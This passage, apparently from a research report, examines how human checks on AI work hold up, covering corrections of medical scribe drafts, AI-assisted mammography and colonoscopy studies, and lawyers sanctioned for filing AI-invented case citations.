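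Doctors in the Danish study did correct the transcriptions, and this took a great deal of their attention. Vase calculated that each doctor was interrupted more than 40 times per shift. The corrections fixed the notes and were also supposed to improve the software, but staff could not see whether they did. A technical fault kept one department's corrections from reaching the vendor for a year without anyone noticing.

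Some clinicians write part of the note themselves. Yazdany does not use the scribe's assessment and plan, because writing that section is part of how she thinks through a case. Writing it herself also keeps a line like "Continue tacrolimus" out of the plan, provided she doesn't copy it from elsewhere in the draft. She can then compare her plan with the rest of the note. Irvine clinicians told Guo and colleagues that they used only the sections they found reliable.

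A few of the clinicians at Irvine prepared parts of their notes before the visit, and others summarised the plan aloud at the end. Clinicians can check the patient's medicines and earlier diagnoses in the draft against notes prepared beforehand, but those notes don't cover decisions made during the visit. A spoken summary helps the scribe produce a better draft, but the same software processes it, so clinicians can't use it as an independent check for the software's mistakes.

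The editing studies and interviews do not count how many clinicians take their own notes while a scribe runs. Even a very short list could help if the doctor compares it with the draft before signing. A list such as "stop tacrolimus, weight loss, bloods in 1 week", written during the visit, is independent of the scribe and could reveal where the draft reversed a decision or left something out.

Social workers use similar transcription tools to write up visits and assessments, and their own notes may matter even more than a doctor's. A doctor can check the drug named in a draft against the prescription, but a social worker may have no other record of what a child said about life at home. The child's exact words can also matter, and a draft that puts them into professional language can change their meaning without including a fact that looks wrong.

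A second record also has drawbacks. Colleagues can't see a private notebook, and it may contain something that never reaches the official file. When the notebook and the file differ, someone has to decide which is right, and a note from the visit is not always more accurate than an AI draft based on everything said.

### What a later check needs

Whether anyone can check a note months later depends largely on what the organisation has kept:

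| What remains | What a later check can find |
|---|---|
| The signed note | Contradictions within the note or with the rest of the patient's record |
| The AI's draft as well | What the clinician changed, but not whether the result was right |
| The transcript as well | Omissions, inventions and reversed decisions, unless the transcript is wrong too |
| The audio as well | Words that the software misheard |

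Providers differ in what they keep. The network in Aslim's study kept audio and transcripts for 30 days. The Swedish scribe processed audio as people spoke and never stored it. Irvine kept both drafts and final notes, so researchers could study the editing there, but they could not tell from those records which version matched the conversation.

Even an audio recording is incomplete, because it doesn't show a rash or where a patient pointed. There are also good reasons to delete recordings, since people tell doctors and social workers things they would not want exposed in a data breach, and some might say less if they knew a recording would be kept for years.

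But deleting recordings also limits who can find an error and when. Suppose a patient comes back after three months, still taking a drug that her doctor meant to stop. If recordings are deleted after 30 days, hers is gone. A saved draft would at least show whether the word "continue" in her note came from the scribe or from the doctor's edit. With only the signed note, the hospital can't tell whether the scribe got the decision wrong, the doctor misspoke or the patient misunderstood.

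## Cancer screening: second readers and detection without the AI

Cancer screening programmes can count many of the cancers they miss, because a missed cancer usually keeps growing until a symptom or a later scan reveals it. When an AI scribe leaves a symptom out of a note, by contrast, nobody may ever find out. Breast screening also had a formal human check long before AI, with two people reading every mammogram (breast X-ray) in much of Europe.

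### Two readers for every mammogram

Each reader, usually a radiologist, decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. Screening finds only about 5 cancers per 1,000 women, and laboratory studies suggest that people miss more targets when targets are rare. A second reader may notice a cancer that the first missed.

In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. That is one extra cancer for about every 2,300 extra readings, which is a lot of work when many countries are short of breast radiologists.

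Programmes settle disagreements between readers in different ways. In Germany, two radiologists read independently, and if either finds something suspicious, they discuss the case with a head radiologist at a consensus conference. Some British centres send only disagreements to this stage, which they call arbitration, while others send every proposed recall. In the Swedish region of Skåne, the second reader can see the first reader's decision, so the second reading was not fully independent even before AI.

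### What readers know before they judge

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* distinguishes three uses of AI in screening: replacing one of the two readers, sorting images by how likely they are to show cancer, and advising a reader who is still deciding. In each case, the independence of the human judgement depends on when the reader sees the AI's result.

If AI replaces one of two radiologists, the other can still judge without seeing its result. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the radiologists read the examinations without access to the AI's results. Any examination the AI scored above a set risk went to the consensus discussion, even if no radiologist had flagged it. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* reports that one radiologist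 plus the AI found 261 cancers, compared with 250 for two radiologists.

The people who settle disagreements do see the AI's opinion. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested this stage on past mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres. They kept the first reader's original decision, replaced the second reader's decision with the AI's, and asked 22 readers to arbitrate in pairs. Google made the AI system, and some of the researchers work there. The women's records covered 39 months of follow-up, so the researchers knew who had later developed cancer.

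Replacing the second reader with the AI cut the number of human readings by 46%, after accounting for women whose images the AI could not process. But arbitrations rose by 142% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, and by 22% at the other centre. Overall accuracy was about the same as with two human readers.

The arbitrators overruled 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 recalls of women without cancer. They also overruled 93 correct recalls, 80 of them for cancers that nobody had found at the original screening. Before arbitration, the human reader and the AI had together flagged 32% of interval cancers (those found between screenings), compared with 15% for two human readers. After arbitration, the figures were 9% for the human reader and the AI and 6% for the two human readers.

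These arbitrators were not following the AI too readily, and they may have trusted it too little. However, in 36 of the 84 overruled cases where the researchers could compare locations, the AI had not marked the cancer correctly. An arbitrator who dismisses a mark on healthy tissue is right about that mark, even if the woman has cancer elsewhere in the breast.

Readers are less independent when AI sorts the images. In MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a randomised trial in southern Sweden, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each examination that scored 1 to 9, and two read each that scored 10. The radiologists knew the score from the start. They first read the images without the AI's marks, then looked at any marks, which the software provided only for scores of 8 to 10.

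Lång's team wanted the score to influence the radiologists, expecting them to recall fewer healthy women when it was low and miss fewer cancers when it was high. But if the software gives a low score to an image that does show cancer, it pushes the only human reader towards missing the cancer too.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a German study in which AI advised radiologists during routine screening. Some of the researchers work for the software's maker. The software labelled clearly unsuspicious examinations "normal" in the radiologist's work list. For highly suspicious ones, it showed nothing until the radiologist had judged the examination. If the radiologist called it unsuspicious, an alert marked the region and prompted a second look. The radiologist's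 first judgement was therefore independent of the AI for examinations the AI rated highly suspicious, but not for those it labelled normal.

Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts they saw, or 48%. The accepted alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses, although the other reader might have found some of these anyway. Rejecting over half the alerts suggests that radiologists were still using their own judgement, but the figure doesn't show how many of the rejected alerts had correctly flagged a cancer.

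### Cancers, recalls and workload

MASAI provides the strongest evidence on outcomes because it randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the cancers found at screening. The Danish figures below come from *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

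| Programme | Cancers found per 1,000 women | Women recalled per 1,000 | Reading workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI, Sweden | 6.4 with AI, 5.0 without | 20.9 with AI, 19.4 without | 44.2% fewer readings |
| PRAIM, Germany | 6.7 with AI, 5.7 without | 37.4 with AI, 38.3 without | Two readers for every woman, as before |
| Denmark | 8.2 with AI, 7.0 without | About 20.5% fewer with AI | 33.5% lower |

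Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the final MASAI results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more, and the trial had set 20% more as the acceptable limit. This shows that AI with far fewer readings was not much worse than double reading, but it does not show that AI prevented interval cancers.

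Gommers and colleagues also reported that sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening found, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the group without AI. About 82 and 93 more, respectively, were interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. The AI group therefore had 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have been found before the next screening. Finding them early may still help the women. But 23 of the 76 were in situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue, and some of these would never have caused harm.

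The German results depend heavily on statistical adjustment. Radiologists chose when to use the AI, and they used it more often on examinations it had labelled normal. Before adjustment, the recall rate was higher with AI (44.5 per 1,000) than without it (38.4), and the gap in cancer detection was smaller than after adjustment (6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without). The Danish figures compare the programme before and after it adopted AI, so other changes could have contributed to the improvement.

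AI's effect on recalls varies between screening programmes. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that recalls fell by 20% in Denmark but rose by 13% in a Spanish programme, and attributes such differences to where programmes set the AI's threshold and how they settle disagreements. The threshold also affects how much work the AI saves, because a programme that sends fewer women's images to a second reader needs fewer readings.

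### Whether readers catch the AI's mistakes

Sensitivity measures radiologists and AI together, so it doesn't show the share of cancers that radiologists catch themselves. Among the first 80,000 women in MASAI, radiologists found six cancers in the 30,464 examinations that the AI scored 1 to 7, or about one in 5,000. Nobody could yet know how many they had missed in that group.

In PRAIM, the AI also assessed the images that radiologists read without it, which allows a rough comparison. Among examinations that the AI classified as normal, radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 (0.13 per 1,000) when at least one of the two readers used the AI, and 25 in 107,164 (0.23 per 1,000) when neither did.

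The "normal" label may have made radiologists less careful. They spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations with that label, compared with 30 seconds on those the AI left unclassified. But among women whose examinations the AI considered normal, radiologists recalled a slightly larger share when they used the AI (1.2%) than when they did not (1.1%), which doesn't look like inattention. The difference in cancers is also small enough that much of it could be due to chance, or to the radiologists' choice of when to use the AI.

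*Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), a study covered by the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, tested this more directly by deliberately giving readers some wrong advice. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

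| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. This is strong evidence that seeing advice before judging a mammogram can change a reader's judgement. It is weaker evidence about actual screening, because no patient was at risk and a rating can be off by one step without changing the decision to recall.

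A later experiment on brain scans found that experience gave more protection. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed scans on which the AI had marked an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery, that was not there. Inexperienced readers called 63.3% of these scans unremarkable without the AI and 23.3% with it. The share fell from 60.0% to 46.7% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% for very experienced ones. Each group gave only 30 such ratings in each condition, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect on the most experienced readers.

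Neither experiment shows what happens after years of working with AI. The results from MASAI, PRAIM and Denmark are each pooled over a whole period, so they can't show whether radiologists came to agree with the AI more often. Lång and colleagues warn that evidence of the AI's safety could lead radiologists to rely on it too much over time. Warren's team expects readers' bias to change with daily experience.

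*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* proposes tracking this by putting each reader's cases in chronological order, recording whether the reader agreed with the AI, and estimating how the odds of agreement change with each session. So far the method has only been studied for feasibility on a computer, not in a screening programme. A rise in agreement would be as ambiguous as a rise in any other approval rate.

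### Colonoscopy before and after AI

A colonoscopy has no routine second reading. A doctor called an endoscopist pulls a camera back through the bowel and looks for growths called polyps. AI can mark suspected polyps with a box on the live video. The standard measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can turn into cancer. Patients of endoscopists with higher rates have a lower risk of bowel cancer after the procedure.

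Radiotherapy staff said they had become slower at planning by hand after using AI, but Budzyń and colleagues (2025) measured unaided performance in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They compared colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. After the introduction, the 19 experienced endoscopists used AI for some patients but still examined others without it.

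The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 colonoscopies) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% CI 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, endoscopists would have found adenomas in about 184 of the 648, about 39 more than they did. After the researchers adjusted for other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower following exposure to AI (odds ratio 0.69, 95% CI 0.53 to 0.89).

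All the centres introduced AI, so the study can't separate its effect from that of anything else that changed between the two periods. *Augmentation or erosion?* mentions time trends, seasonal variation and differences between patients as possible explanations. Older people and men have more polyps, for example, so the detection rate can fall if more young women have a colonoscopy. The adjusted analysis accounts for the differences the researchers recorded, but there may be others.

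Workload could also have contributed. The 648 colonoscopies exclude those the endoscopists performed with AI in the same three months. If they were doing more procedures in total, they may have been more tired or hurried when they worked without AI. Data from similar centres that had not introduced AI would have helped to test the seasonal explanation, and a count of each endoscopist's procedures per day would have helped to test the workload explanation.

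Even if AI did cause the fall, the endoscopists may not have lost any skill. Gan and Gan point out that the study doesn't separate a loss of skill from a change in effort. An endoscopist who is used to seeing a box around each polyp may search the screen less actively when there are no boxes. This habit could form or disappear within weeks, whereas a lost skill would probably take longer to rebuild. The hospital would need a different remedy in each case, although a missed adenoma is just as bad for the patient.

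A published comment, *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, urges caution about the findings but treats them as a sign that AI may change how endoscopists behave.

### A different result in Norway

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each endoscopist worked without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers counted the share of colonoscopies with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more:

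| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced group while they had it. Neither group's rate after its removal differed significantly from its rate before AI.

After the AI was removed, the less experienced group's detection rate fell only part of the way back to its earlier level, mostly because endoscopists with higher rates before AI did a larger share of the colonoscopies. The three with the lowest rates before AI performed only 56 of the group's 476 colonoscopies after the removal. If all seven endoscopists had gone back to their own earlier rates, the group's rate would have been 35.8%, almost exactly what the researchers found.

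For the experienced group, the odds ratio between the first and last periods was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). A lasting fall as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69 is therefore unlikely in this group, but a smaller one is possible. The Polish and Norwegian intervals overlap between 0.76 and 0.89. For a group that starts at 28.3%, that range means a fall of about two to five percentage points, so a modest decline is consistent with both studies.

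The studies also differed in that the Polish endoscopists were still using AI for other patients, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that AI may weaken detection only while endoscopists are still using it. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less across the screen when AI was on, which fits a temporary habit.

The experienced Norwegian endoscopists may also have relied on the AI very little, in which case removing it would have affected them less. It did not improve their detection rate, and some endoscopists found its sound signal disturbing. The Norwegian measure would also not show any decline in finding polyps smaller than 5 mm, and it depended on endoscopists' own size estimates.

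Other studies also fail to confirm a decline. Pedersen and colleagues describe one by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI held steady over the three years after AI was introduced. But endoscopists may have improved with experience in that time, which could hide a loss caused by AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that training with AI improved trainees' later colonoscopies. The study covered only six endoscopists, so a couple of unusually good ones could have produced the result.

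Clinicians may get worse at detection without AI during periods when they use it for other patients, but the evidence so far is not conclusive. There is little sign of a large loss that lasts after they stop using AI.

### Good results with AI, unknown results without it

MASAI is a rough test of the same question for mammography. The same 16 radiologists read for both groups and rolled a die before each session to decide which group to read. A radiologist reading without AI might therefore have used it the day before, much like the Polish endoscopists. If this weakened their unaided reading, they would have found fewer cancers than usual in the standard group, and the AI would look better than it is.

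The results show no sign of a large decline in detection. Screening found 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women in the standard group, and the programme had been finding about 5 before the trial. A fall of one-fifth, as in the Polish study, would have lowered the rate to about 4. But rounding in the earlier figure could hide a smaller decline, and double reading can hide a decline in one radiologist if the other catches what they miss.

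A formal check can therefore stay in place after AI is introduced and produce good results while the people doing it get worse at working without AI. Results with AI would not show the decline. The Polish researchers could see it only because the centres kept examining some patients without AI and recorded what the endoscopists found.

Gan and Gan's model suggests why an organisation might let this happen even if it foresees the loss. The better an automated checker is, the less extra human skill adds while the checker works, so the organisation has less reason to pay for practice. In their invented example, a better checker raises the share of errors found from 86.8% to 99.3%. The organisation then stops routine practice, and when the checker first fails, staff find 21.5% of errors. They would have found 75.0% if the organisation had used the weaker checker.

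How much practice radiologists get at reading without AI depends on how a programme uses it. If AI replaces the second reader, the first reader can still judge every mammogram without help. In the MASAI trial, radiologists in the AI group read without a risk score only when the software failed to produce one, which happened for 306 of nearly 40,000 women. If that arrangement became standard, a radiologist who reads 5,000 examinations a year would read about 40 without a score. At 5 cancers per 1,000 examinations, those 40 would include a cancer about once every five years.

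## Legal work: checking citations before filing

Checking legal citations should have been the verification practice people were most likely to keep up after AI arrived. Anyone with access to a legal database can find out in a minute or two whether a court decision cited in a brief exists, whereas a radiologist may wait years to learn that she missed a cancer. Lawyers were also checking citations long before AI, and courts can punish them for filing false ones.

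### Who checked citations before AI

Lawyers support their arguments with earlier decisions, and each citation shows where to find one. "91 F.4th 610" means page 610 of volume 91 of the Federal Reporter's fourth series, where *Park v. Kim* begins. A careful lawyer looks up the case, reads it to see whether it supports the argument, compares any quotation with the original and checks that no later court has overruled the case.

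The lawyer who signs a brief often leaves citation checking to somebody else. In his *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023), the federal judge P. Kevin Castel wrote that good lawyers appropriately get help from junior lawyers, law students and research databases. But the signer remains responsible. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a brief certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law, and their firm normally shares the liability. Once the brief is filed, opposing lawyers have good reason to look for mistakes. A judge's law clerks, who help with research and drafting, may also check both sides' citations and those in the judge's own opinions.

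Before AI, lawyers found cases in books and databases of real decisions, so finding a case usually also confirmed that it existed. A chatbot can cite a case that doesn't exist, so lawyers now have to check separately that each case is real. The officers of the Royal Majesty lost a check in a similar way when they began copying the ship's position from the GPS instead of observing it themselves.

Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* sorts false citations into five kinds. A database lookup catches only two: cases that don't exist and citations attached to the wrong case name. Someone has to read the decision to find the other three, which include altered quotations and real cases that don't support the argument.

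### Mata v. Avianca

Castel's order came in a lawsuit that Roberto Mata filed against the airline Avianca in 2022, alleging that a metal serving cart had struck his knee during a flight. The case moved to a federal court where his lawyer was not admitted to practise. A colleague became the attorney of record while the first lawyer kept drafting the briefs, according to Reed Smith's *Mata v. Avianca, Inc*.

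In *Mata v. Avianca*, one of Mata's lawyers used ChatGPT for research, and the resulting brief cited at least six decisions that did not exist. According to *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database by the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin, Mata's lawyers stood by the cases when Avianca's lawyers and the court questioned them. They then filed supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. Searching for the full text in a legal database would have revealed the problem, but the lawyers got it from ChatGPT.

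Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also made them write to Mata and to each judge the brief had falsely named as the author of a decision. At the time, the programmer Simon Willison suspected the story would spread widely enough to keep other lawyers from making the same mistake. Two years later, he called that assumption naive (Willison, 2025).

### More than 2,000 decisions and no denominator

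Charlotin's database covers decisions from around the world in which a court or tribunal found, or implied, that a party had relied on material invented by AI, mostly false citations. An opponent's allegation is not enough for inclusion, although Charlotin includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. He does not try to track every fake citation.

The table combines his own count for May 2026 with counts reported by MPR News (2025), by Sugar (2026), in *A Spoonful Of Sugar*, and by Vaquill, a vendor that checked the database in October 2026:

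| Date | Decisions in the database | Average added per day since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| 10 July 2025 | 206 | |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 4.0 |
| 11 August 2026 | 1,870 | 4.8 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.2 |

Some of the additions are older decisions that Charlotin learned about late, so the last column only approximates the number of decisions courts issued. But most of the additions are recent. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker with 2,203 matters, 1,264 of them from 2026.

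We can't tell from these numbers how often lawyers fail to check, because nobody knows how many filings contain AI-generated citations. The number of recorded cases depends on how many AI-assisted documents people file, what share of those contain a false citation, and what share of the false citations end up in a decision that Charlotin finds. If people file 100,000 AI-assisted documents, 1% contain a false citation, and one in ten of those is recorded, there will be 100 cases. If filings then rise to a million and one in five is recorded, there will be 800 cases, even if the share with a false citation falls to 0.4%.

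The database certainly misses many errors. *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, gives three reasons: many false citations go unnoticed, courts don't mention all those they notice, and most decisions come from state trial courts whose rulings are hard to find. Other collections have the same problem. Law360 Canada (2026) reports that Canadian courts flagged fictitious cases in 7 decisions in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 24 in the first ten weeks of 2026, but it found these by searching published decisions for keywords.

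Many of the people who file false citations aren't lawyers. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, the barrister Matthew Lee (2026) provisionally classifies 64% of his 100 British entries as involving people or companies without a lawyer, or lawyers representing themselves. Another 18% involve lawyers or law-firm teams acting for others. The rest are mixed or unclear, and the collection includes suspected and disputed cases. People filing their first legal document have no habit of checking citations to lose, so much of the growth may have little to do with professional checking. Lee warns that his figures don't show which group makes more errors.

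### Two judges whose drafts went out early

Two US district judges have described failed checks in their own chambers, whereas court decisions usually describe other people's. In July 2025 both judges withdrew rulings that contained errors. In October Senator Charles Grassley asked them about AI, and they replied in letters to the courts' administrative office.

Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey issued an opinion in a securities case on 30 June. Twenty-two days later, the defendants' lawyers pointed out problems including invented quotations and misstated case outcomes (Grassley, 2025). Neals (2025) explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research even though he had banned this, but only orally. Every draft was supposed to go through several levels of review, including citation-checking software, but somebody docketed an early draft that had skipped them.

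Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi gave a similar account of how errors got into a restraining order against a state law on teaching about diversity. According to The Washington Times (2025), the order quoted text that was not in the law and treated people who were not parties to the case as litigants. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to draft the order from material on the docket. The court then posted an early draft that had not been through the final review.

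Neither judge had ended citation checking. By their accounts, staff skipped it by mistake, because the drafts could be docketed without it. The letters don't show whether the usual review was thorough or would have caught the errors. Both judges describe it in almost the same general terms, and neither explains how the draft came to be docketed or whether he had read it.

Neals has since put his AI ban in writing and strengthened his review policy. Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review every draft independently, and his staff attach printouts from Westlaw, a legal database, of every case the draft cites. They can't print an invented case from Westlaw, so they have to look up each case to comply. But a printout doesn't prove that anyone read it, and a draft can still go out early unless the person posting it checks for the attachments.

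### A written policy that lawyers did not follow

On 9 April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the most prestigious US law firms, filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy case involving companies linked to the Prince Group. A week later the opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, pointed out errors in the motion. Legal Cheek's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises after AI hallucinations appear in court document* (2026) reports that these included a case that did not exist and a misquotation of the Bankruptcy Code.

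Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) wrote in its letter to the court that its lawyers have to complete two training modules before they can use generative AI, and that it tracks whether they finish them. The training tells them to "trust nothing and verify everything". The office manual requires them to check every citation from an AI tool independently. The firm said that its AI policies "were not followed" in preparing the motion.

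The lawyers skipped the check designed for AI, but the firm also had an older, general procedure for reviewing citations. According to the letter, this review did not identify the false citations. It is unclear how thoroughly anyone carried it out, if at all. The motion was urgent, which may have left reviewers little time, but the firm did not offer that as an explanation.

The attached list corrects 21 paragraphs of the motion. Many of the corrections change page numbers, dates or quoted words. The firm says people caused some of the errors, wholly or partly, but does not say which. When its lawyers reread the other filings in the case, they found more mistakes, including misquoted bankruptcy rules, which the firm did not believe came from AI. Its ordinary review was therefore missing errors even without AI. Before AI, a missed mistake was more likely to be a wrong page number than an invented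 case, so a weak review did less damage.

According to the lawyer David Lat, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI Hallucinations in Filing by a Top Law Firm* (2026), Boies Schiller had itself made a similar mistake in 2025 and had later missed AI errors in a document from co-counsel. Mistakes are probably easier to find in an opponent's work than in a colleague's, because lawyers read an opponent's brief looking for weaknesses, and finding one helps their client.

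### Leaving the check to a colleague

When several lawyers work on a document, each may expect another to check it. Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply* describes an example at an Illinois firm of about 440 lawyers. A partner with 11 years' experience used ChatGPT to write part of a brief, knowing that other partners would review it. They did review it, but the lead lawyer told the court that he did not consider checking the cases part of his final review.

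The firm had a rule requiring lawyers to review AI output "meticulously". An earlier version had also required approval before using AI in a brief. The partner said she knew that AI could "hallucinate" but not that it could invent case law, although she and some of her colleagues had published articles about the dangers of unverified AI. The lead lawyer pointed out that only one of the 58 cited cases was false. The opposing lawyers then found 14 instances where a cited case did not support the claim. In December 2025 the court fined the firm $50,000 and the partner $10,000.

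A late draft, like a vague division of labour, can leave citations unchecked. *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* (Keckley, 2026) reports that a Delaware magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief with invented authorities, but fined only two. The third, the local counsel, said he had received the brief at the last minute, but accepted responsibility for it.

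### Checking AI with more AI

Some lawyers use another AI tool to check citations. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a trademark case in New York, 14 of the 60 cases in a lawyer's brief did not exist. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) reports that the lawyer had run the brief through three rounds of AI review and never checked the citations himself.

The three rounds can't have been independent checks with reasonable catch rates. If each round had removed half of the false cases, the draft would have started with 112, which is implausible for a brief that ended up citing 60. The tools may have missed the same false cases, reviewed the wording instead of the citations, or added new false cases.

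According to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), a law clerk found fabricated quotations in a Louisiana lawyer's first draft. The lawyer asked Claude, the chatbot that had written the draft, to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that either did not appear in the cited decisions or misrepresented them.

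Specialist legal tools can make the check seem unnecessary, because lawyers are used to trusting the databases behind them. *Commit or Abstain?* mentions an October 2026 case in which someone admitted relying on a Westlaw AI tool without confirming its output. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, which found that legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. Newer versions may do better, but an AI summary can still differ from the decision it describes, even when both are on the same website.

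### Penalties, certificates and automated checkers

Courts have raised the penalties since *Mata*. In *Flycatcher*, Judge Katherine Polk Failla entered a default judgment in February 2026, so the lawyer's client lost the case. In October she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* mentions a Florida case in which attorney fees came to more than $85,000. Sugar counts seven courts that sanctioned lawyers or litigants over AI fabrications in the first six days of August 2026.

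With penalties this large, checking citations is worthwhile even if a false one is unlikely. Looking up 60 cases at two minutes each takes two hours, or $800 at an assumed rate of $400 an hour. By the break-even rule, that is worth paying to remove a 3% risk of a $38,878 bill, even before counting the lost case. But a lawyer who believes the risk is one in 10,000 expects checking to save less than $4, and doubling the penalty would raise that to only about $8. The lawyer in Louisiana believed Claude's output was accurate, so a larger fine might not have changed his mind, but evidence of the tool's error rate could have.

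Many courts have also added rules about AI. Sugar counts 797 court orders that address its use in filings. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), some federal courts' standing orders require lawyers to disclose AI use and certify that they verified the output. UNC Law Library reports that the Florida Supreme Court amended the state's rules in May 2026 to require filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited". *Commit or Abstain?* describes similar proposals from the State Bar of California and in Texas.

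Lawyers who sign a filing already have a duty to make a reasonable inquiry, so a certificate mostly restates that duty. It could still help when several lawyers share a document, because whoever signs the certificate has to ask who checked the cases. The Illinois partner and her lead lawyer might have discovered this way that neither had checked them. But people can sign a certificate as automatically as they click "approve". None of these sources compares filings from before and after a certificate rule, so the rule's effect is unknown.

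The evidence for training and written policies has the same gap. Sullivan & Cromwell tracked who had finished its training, but to find out whether lawyers followed the policy, the firm would have had to look up the citations in some of their filings.

Software can do part of that work. Charlotin has built an automated citation checker, and the Princeton group has created a test for such tools, with 1,300 excerpts from real appellate briefs in which the researchers planted false citations. They chose briefs filed between 2012 and 2021 because these were unlikely to contain AI errors already. A tool that looks up each case in a database is independent of the chatbot that drafted the brief, and it doesn't get tired. But Neals and Wingate both noted that many citation checkers now include AI, and both have their clerks verify the results. A lookup also misses false quotations from real cases,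 which Sugar describes as harder to catch than invented cases.

### Whether sanctions keep lawyers checking

The argument for sanctions is that they discourage people from skipping checks by penalizing those who do. Courts also use sanctions to deter. The *Mata v Avianca* sanctions order quotes the rule that a penalty should be no more than is needed to deter the lawyer and others in a similar position.

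Some lawyers were not deterred. After Failla questioned the false citations in *Flycatcher*, the lawyer responded with a document that contained another false citation, then filed a further brief that cited a nonexistent case. Mondaq's *Court Sanctions Highlight Potential Risks Of Using Unchecked AI In Litigation* quotes Failla's finding that he "was not dissuaded by court orders or the threat of sanctions". Another court had also sanctioned the Illinois partner, for a motion with at least 12 invalid citations.

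Cases overall show the same pattern. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) identified more than 1,000 filings with hallucinated citations and concluded that the problem was "not yet self-correcting". In June 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, said the problem showed "no sign of abating" (quoted by Sugar). Better models have not solved the problem either. *Who Checks the Citations?* also tested eight generations of ChatGPT models on 92 legal drafting tasks, and GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. OpenAI has since released newer models.

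But these collections contain only failures. A lawyer who reads about *Mata*, looks up her citations and deletes a false one before filing never appears in Charlotin's database. Sanctions could have persuaded most lawyers to check even though the number of cases rose, since more people use AI and courts have become better at noticing its mistakes. Many of the cases also involve people without a lawyer, who have no licence to lose and are less likely to have heard about earlier penalties.

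The cases also reach the database late. The *Flycatcher* lawyer filed his first false brief in June 2025, eight months before the default judgment, and the Delaware lawyers filed theirs the year before their fines. Many of the 2026 decisions therefore concern documents filed before the heaviest penalties, so they can't show whether those penalties work.

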